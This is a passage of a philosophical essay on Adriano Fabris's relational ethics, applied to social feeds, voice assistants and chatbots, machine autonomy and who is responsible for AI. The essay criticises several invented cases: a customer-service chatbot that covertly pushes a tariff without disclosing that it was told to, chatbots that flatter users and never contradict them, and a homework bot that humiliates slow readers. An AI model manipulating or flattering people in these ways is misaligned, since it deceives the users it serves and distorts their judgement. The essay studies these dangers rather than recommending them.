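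Fabris's second requirement, that relations hold only between parties who remain different, does rule out some feeds. If designers raise their numbers by grouping people who already think alike and rewarding them for repeating one another, they weaken the differences that a relation needs. But a feed could just as easily introduce a retired welder in Taranto to a student in Oslo, who are different and will remain so, and the requirement doesn't limit the number of such introductions.

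The requirement is a stronger objection to the designers' measure of success. They count every contact as one unit and so treat the welder and the student as replaceable, which is the indifference that Fabris criticises. They also ignore whether the two treat each other well. Fabris does not want difference to turn into discord, but if an insulting post draws more replies from strangers than a courteous one, this feed will show the insult more prominently and count every angry reply as a success.

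Fabris could also reply that a feed blocks relations when it takes up the time people need for other relations, including offline ones. This would explain why leaving the virtual environment can satisfy the rule. But then the rule cannot be applied by counting relations. Someone has to judge which ones are worth having, and the 2019 essay helps more with that than the 2021 talk. Under its principle, people should do what promotes the relation they are in and not destroy it, which gives the old friend a claim that the twenty strangers lack.

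### Has Fabris repeated Apel's mistake?

Fabris criticised Apel for presenting moral norms as facts about speech, and the rule is open to the same criticism. If all action sets up relations, then manipulation and harassment do too, so this structure alone cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. Fabris distinguishes them by saying that a good relation gives rise to others, but a false rumour does this too, as each person who hears it tells someone new. If Fabris replies that these are not good relations, he is using a standard other than their capacity to multiply.

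In the talk, Fabris says that the principle of relation already animates the environment in which people live, but that people are still called on to realise it. This closely resembles Apel's claim that speakers have always already recognised the norms and must also recognise them freely. Fabris openly says that the structure has to become an imperative before it can guide anyone, and he later accepts that his theory and his ethics support each other in a circle. He is more candid than he would be if he claimed a strict derivation, but these admissions do not show that promoting relations is right.

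De Angelis replies to an article by Fabris on digital environments in *Un'etica o un'ascetica per essere liberi e governare il nuovo mondo?* De Angelis does not reject an ethics suited to these environments, but similarly asks where its criteria of good and evil would come from, since systems that only calculate cannot supply them. De Angelis argues that people would first need an "ascetic" discipline, a detachment from the digital world. The ability to leave that Fabris describes is a milder form of this detachment. Detachment gives people room to judge, but they still need criteria for judging.

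Crosato (2022) wrote *Cosa c'è di nuovo nelle nuove tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione* after a new edition of Fabris's 2012 book on the new technologies came out. Crosato asks whether the book's theses still help to interpret the world now that the infosphere has become people's habitat, and proposes a further step inspired by the ethics of what people owe to future generations.

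The rule is hard to apply to future generations, because people not yet born cannot join a conversation or object to what others say in it. Small children raise a similar problem. Parents who post pictures of their daughter every day may gain many new contacts, while she grows up to find that strangers already know about her childhood. Under the rule, this counts against the parents only if the rule also protects relations that she might one day want to begin in her own way.

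## Voice assistants, robots and generative AI

Fabris wants the rule of promoting relations to guide machines as well as people, so he has to explain what kind of partner a machine can be. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri make this harder to explain because they talk. In *Problemi etici nell'uso delle ICTs*, slides for a 2021 talk, Fabris observes that people are more inclined to treat a device as a person when it communicates. He cites a 2018 survey by the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson, in which 37% of respondents said they would like a love affair with Cortana, Alexa or Siri. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded.

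A device that answers politely encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that lack them, but people do this with much less than a voice. Fabris also mentions a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings with intentions.

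In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a close but imperfect likeness suddenly makes them uneasy. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. In *Etica e intelligenza artificiale*, slides for a conference of the Italian research network GARR in May 2026, Fabris connects it with the way people swing between trusting machines and fearing them. But Mori was thinking of how robots look and move. A voice assistant has no face, so its users may never feel the unease that would remind them that they are talking to a machine.

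### Copy and model

In the short essay *Etica delle macchine*, Fabris traces anthropomorphism partly to language. People say that machines have "intelligence", "choose" and even show "empathy". He finds this understandable, since nobody wants to add a complicated qualification to every sentence. According to the GARR slides, the meaning of these words narrows while the range of things they apply to widens. If "intelligence" comes to mean reaching a goal efficiently, for example, a navigation app has it, and tact no longer counts as intelligence.

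Once people and machines seem to be on the same level, people can judge each by the standard of the other. At first they treat the machine as a copy and judge it by how well it matches them. Then they treat it as a model for themselves, because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Fabris compares this with Ludwig Feuerbach's account of religion, in which people project their own qualities onto God and then worship them. According to Fossa, the 2018 book describes people both attributing human traits to robots and coming to understand human traits in terms borrowed from machines.

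Fabris thinks this puts people in a competition with the machine that they lose. They begin to see themselves as "imperfect automata", a phrase he takes from Descartes, and either look forward to leaving their humanity behind or submit to the new technological order. He calls this submission "voluntary servitude", borrowing the term from Étienne de La Boétie, who asked in the sixteenth century why people obey a tyrant whose power consists only of their obedience.

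The account probably puts too much blame on words. People can say that the sun rises without misunderstanding the astronomy, and a driver who knows that a navigation app is a program may still follow it down a farm track. Convenience explains that better than anthropomorphism does. Fossa reports a more ordinary example from the book, a word processor that suggests some words and corrects others unasked. Such software turns something people do freely into a procedure, which often helps them and sometimes restricts them. A man who accepts the suggested reply to a friend's message because it sounds better than his own is letting his phone set the standard for how he writes to his friends, even though he doesn't mistake it for a person.

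### Following a procedure and choosing to follow it

Fabris separates people from machines by distinguishing two kinds of autonomy. In Fossa's summary, full autonomy is the capacity to define criteria, rules, values and meanings and to act on them, while relative autonomy is the capacity to adjust behaviour to criteria that somebody else has set. In the 2021 slides, Fabris argues that many devices can regulate their own processes (*autoregolare*) by learning from their surroundings, but cannot make the regulations (*autoregolamentare*). He adds that following a procedure is not the same as choosing to follow it.

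A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a flat and which rooms collect the most dust, but it can't decide that a child's half-built tower matters more today than a clean floor. A nurse working through a checklist also follows a procedure, but if the patient panics, she can decide whether to continue or put the checklist down.

The distinction is clear for vacuum cleaners but much less clear for chatbots, which can state a rule, criticise it and decline to apply it. Tironi (2025), in a magazine feature on AI in schools, quotes Fabris as saying that AI works through established steps and so has a procedural, calculating and quantitative intelligence, whereas human intelligence is empathic and intuitive and can overturn the table when things go badly. This is a poor description of generative AI. Engineers train a chatbot's network on examples rather than writing out the steps by which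 it answers, and they often can't predict what it will do. In the same feature, Fabris himself calls systems that learn from their environment unpredictable. Calculation also doesn't rule out results that people would call intuitive if they came from a colleague.

Fabris would do better to drop the comparison of abilities and rely on the claim about choice, though that claim also needs more work. People don't choose their first values either, since parents and teachers supply them, but adults can later examine those values and give some up. If a future system revised its own goals in a lasting way and gave reasons, Fabris could accept this as full autonomy, but then the difference between people and machines would depend on how far engineering had progressed. He could instead call it one more procedure, whatever the system did, but then no behaviour could count against the distinction, and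 it would have to rest on something else, such as consciousness.

In *Per un'etica dell'intelligenza artificiale nei sistemi socio-tecnologici*, a paper in the form of a dialogue, Fabris and Vincenzo Ambriola, a computer scientist at Pisa, discuss how AI relates to common sense, in what sense a machine could have a "consciousness", and what "training" means for systems such as ChatGPT (Ambriola and Fabris, 2024). They are especially concerned with the consequences for human communities. "Consciousness" and "training" are apt topics because people used both words for living beings before applying them to software.

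### Can a chatbot share a space?

Two of Fabris's statements from 2021 seem to be in tension. In the talk on digital environments, he says that human and artificial action have the same relational structure and that both help to build the environment. In the slides on communication devices, he concludes that people will have a right relation with machines only if they think of machines as machines and human beings as human beings.

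The statements are compatible if the first is about what an action does, which is to connect things, and the second is about who can choose the standards for it. An automatic switchboard and a human operator both connect callers, but only the operator can decide that a frightened caller should not have to wait. In *The transformation of Human Ethics in an Age of Technological Challenges*, Fabris (2023) argues along these lines that ethics can no longer concern only human beings, because artificial agents now act with different levels of autonomy and need a different kind of ethics.

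This still leaves open what happens in a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose the father from the hearing-aid example complains to a chatbot, instead of to his daughter, that the family talk over him at lunch. The chatbot asks where he usually sits, suggests a chair with its back to the wall, and proposes a tactful way to raise the matter. It has responded to his complaint, and by the standard thesis the exchange is excellent.

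By Fabris's account something is missing, because sharing is a choice for which the speaker is responsible, and a machine with only relative autonomy cannot make that choice. The daughter could promise that Sunday would go differently, and her father could reproach her if it didn't. The chatbot can produce the words of a promise, but it won't be at lunch to keep it. Fabris makes a similar point when he describes Alan Turing's imitation game as a conjuring trick. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge guesses wrong, the machine's performance was convincing, but we still don't know what lay behind it. This would not have troubled Turing much, since he proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines think, which he considered too vague to discuss.

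Making full autonomy the condition for sharing is open to a serious objection. A mother who babbles back at her eight-month-old baby is communicating with him, though he can no more set criteria or answer for them than a chatbot can. Fabris could reply that she answers for both of them, but then the father might answer for both himself and the chatbot, and the condition would exclude nothing. A more promising reply seems to be that the baby has something of his own at stake, since what she does can comfort or frighten him. Whether any machine has something at stake is again a question about consciousness, which relative autonomy doesn't settle.

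"Simulation" is not quite the right word either, because the father may really move his chair. Fossa points out that a robot's operation mediates a human element, however autonomous the robot appears. This suggests that the father is in a relation with the people who designed the chatbot and decided how it should respond to him, and perhaps, through its advice, with his family. The chatbot is part of the environment in which these relations take place. The arrangement goes wrong when he finds the chatbot so patient that he stops raising the matter at home.

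Massimo De Angelis anticipates this danger in the magazine *Lisander*, in a reply to Fabris that apparently answers the same opening article that Festa criticised. He compares life with AI to living in a room of mirrors, because the system uses what it learns about its users to give them what already suits them and never contradicts them. If the chatbot agrees with the father that his family are inconsiderate, it will not point out that he has refused three hearing tests. This is a loss on Fabris's account, because he requires the parties to a relation to remain different. Designers can reduce the loss by training a chatbot to disagree, but they then have to decide when it should.

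### Ethics in, of and for AI

In his abstract for the GARR conference, Fabris asked whether ethics is useful for AI at a time when deregulation seems to be prevailing worldwide. He answered by dividing the ethics of AI into three parts, each with a practical task. Ethics in AI concerns the software itself, and its task is to train machines ethically. Ethics of AI concerns how people interact with artificial agents, and its task is to educate people. Ethics for AI analyses and justifies the universal values at stake in relations among people, machines and the wider environment, and its task is to get people to share those values. Fabris used the prepositions differently in his earlier work, where ethics "in" ICTs guided people's conduct inside digital environments.

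A chatbot that helps children with homework needs all three. Its developers can train it to ask for the pupil's own attempt before it explains anything. A teacher can show the class when it is appropriate to use it. Someone also has to justify valuing a child's learning over the time she spends using the product, ideally in terms that both a ministry in Rome and a company in California can accept.

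The slides also include the claim that entities acting with some autonomy can count as moral subjects, or "artificial moral agents". This is surprising given what Fabris has said about relative autonomy, but it makes sense if "moral agent" means something whose actions can be good or bad, without implying that it deserves blame for them. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a similar distinction in 2004. For example, a homework chatbot that humiliates slow readers is acting badly, and its developers should correct it, but it would be odd to resent the chatbot.

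Developers who try to train a chatbot to prioritise learning may teach it only a habit that applies to one subject. Suppose they give it thousands of examples in which a pupil asks for the answer to an algebra problem and the right response is to ask for her working. The chatbot learns to do this every time, but when a boy asks for a finished history essay, it writes one. More varied examples might extend the habit, and so might explanations of why it matters, but the developers would have to test whether they had.

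Fabris relies on involvement to get people to act on principles they already know. The homework case suggests that involvement also helps people recognise when a principle applies to a new case, which he does not discuss. A teacher who is engaged by the aim of helping children learn will recognise the essay as the same problem in a new form. If training could make a machine equally reliable in new cases, it would do much of what involvement does for people, even if the machine had chosen nothing. Most parents would prefer such a machine to a free and inventive tutor who sold essays. Fabris's distinction between following and choosing is relevant to who is answerable for the chatbot, but it is of little use to parents judging which one is safe.

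Developers also need to know what to train for, which again raises De Angelis's question of where the criteria of good and evil come from. He rules out the machine as their source, and he doubts that modern Western thought can supply them because it no longer refers to anything beyond the world. Fabris also thinks that religious obligation has lost its authority, and he looks for a substitute in relation itself.

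In the slides, Fabris asserts that a universally shared ethics for AI is possible. But if principles become universal only as people come to share them, as he argues elsewhere, developers have to choose a training target before people share those principles. Two school systems may agree that a chatbot should help children learn, even though one takes learning to mean memorising and the other takes it to mean questioning the textbook.

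### A chatbot that sells

Persuasion is a good test of whether ethical training aims at more than effectiveness. In another invented example, an electricity company wants customers to switch to a fixed tariff and tries two versions of its chatbot. One answers questions about bills and adds a remark favouring the tariff whenever it can, without revealing that it has been told to. The other tells customers at the start that the company would like them to switch, explains why they should, and answers objections.

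On the standard thesis, the company should keep whichever version persuades more customers, which might well be the open one, since it can meet each objection directly. By that measure, a covert version that changed nobody's mind would only have wasted money. Fabris's view explains why it would still wrong customers, who cannot answer an argument they don't know anyone is making. His view does not imply that covert persuasion works better than honest persuasion.

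Being open does not automatically make the chatbot a partner in dialogue as Fabris describes it. Dialogue requires each party to be ready to change position, and this chatbot will recommend the fixed tariff however good the customer's reasons for refusing are. If it can tell a customer who is moving house in two months that the tariff would be a mistake, the company has left some room for what she says. If it can't, she is still better off knowing that she is a target.

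### Who answers for the machine

Fabris calls responsibility the key problem of action in the technological age. People usually limit responsibility to what they control, but he tells Tironi that they must give up the idea of controlling systems that learn and think instead in terms of interacting with them. As Fossa reports, Fabris still asks people to take responsibility even for actions that partly escape their control once those actions enter the network, so a company could not use its lack of control as an excuse.

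Under Italian law, a dog's owner is generally liable for a bite even if the dog had run away, because the owner chose to keep the dog and is best placed to prevent the harm. Similar reasoning applies to a company that provides a chatbot for its customers. Air Canada denied liability after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible.

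The alternative would be to hold the machine responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament, following a report by Mady Delvaux, asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage. Fabris lists the proposal among the consequences of treating devices as agents. His distinction counts against using this status to punish robots, since a machine that cannot choose its criteria cannot reproach itself for them. The status might still be a useful legal device for paying compensation, as a limited company is, provided that the robots' makers could not use it to avoid liability.

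Ambriola and Fabris returned to accountability in *Per un'ecologia dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a short book of dialogues that includes a conversation with an artificial entity. According to the Pirelli Foundation's *Artificial intelligence, ethics alongside technology*, they conclude that designers should follow principles such as transparency, accountability and respect for inviolable rules, and that accountability for training should be separate from accountability for operation. The separation is useful because, if a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the fault may lie with the developer who trained it on bad data or with the pharmacy chain that used it without a pharmacist to check. The call for inviolable rules also makes relative autonomy something designers ought to preserve, as well as a description of machines.

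In the GARR slides, Fabris rejects deregulation and proposes two connected means of regulating AI, professional codes and ethical principles. His reason is that people need guidance in making their choices, which supports having principles but does not show that anyone will follow them. Fabris found that few journalists obeyed their codes, and a chatbot company that gives up profitable manipulation may lose customers to one that does not. Binding law can remove that disadvantage by applying to both companies. This is a better argument against deregulation than the need for guidance.

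### Supported or replaced

Fabris closed the GARR talk by asking whether human beings will choose to be supported by machines or replaced by them. His book *La filosofia nell'epoca dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) is organised around the same question, according to a review in Il Regno (2026). He addresses it in most detail when discussing schools. He tells Tironi that students who have AI write their outlines and summaries seem to be exploiting it, but they lose skills and end up with the opposite of an education. He thinks parents have already lost the battle over social media, so schools have to teach pupils to use AI as a support.

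The argument is convincing for tasks that people do to learn. Summarising a chapter teaches a pupil to find the main point, and a chatbot's summary, even a better one, leaves her without that practice. The argument is weaker for tasks that people do only for the result. Loredana Perla, an education scholar at Bari who wrote *Insegnare con l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025) with Fabris, is happy for AI to take over teachers' registers and reports. Replacing teachers in this work may give them more time to support their pupils.

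People also don't always make the choice for themselves. In a chapter title in Fabris and Perla's book, Perla writes that AI will not replace humans, "perhaps", but that humans with AI will replace those without it. A translator may be willing to work with a chatbot, but if her agency now needs one person with a chatbot where it used to need four people, the chatbot supports her only if the agency keeps her. Otherwise, it replaces her.
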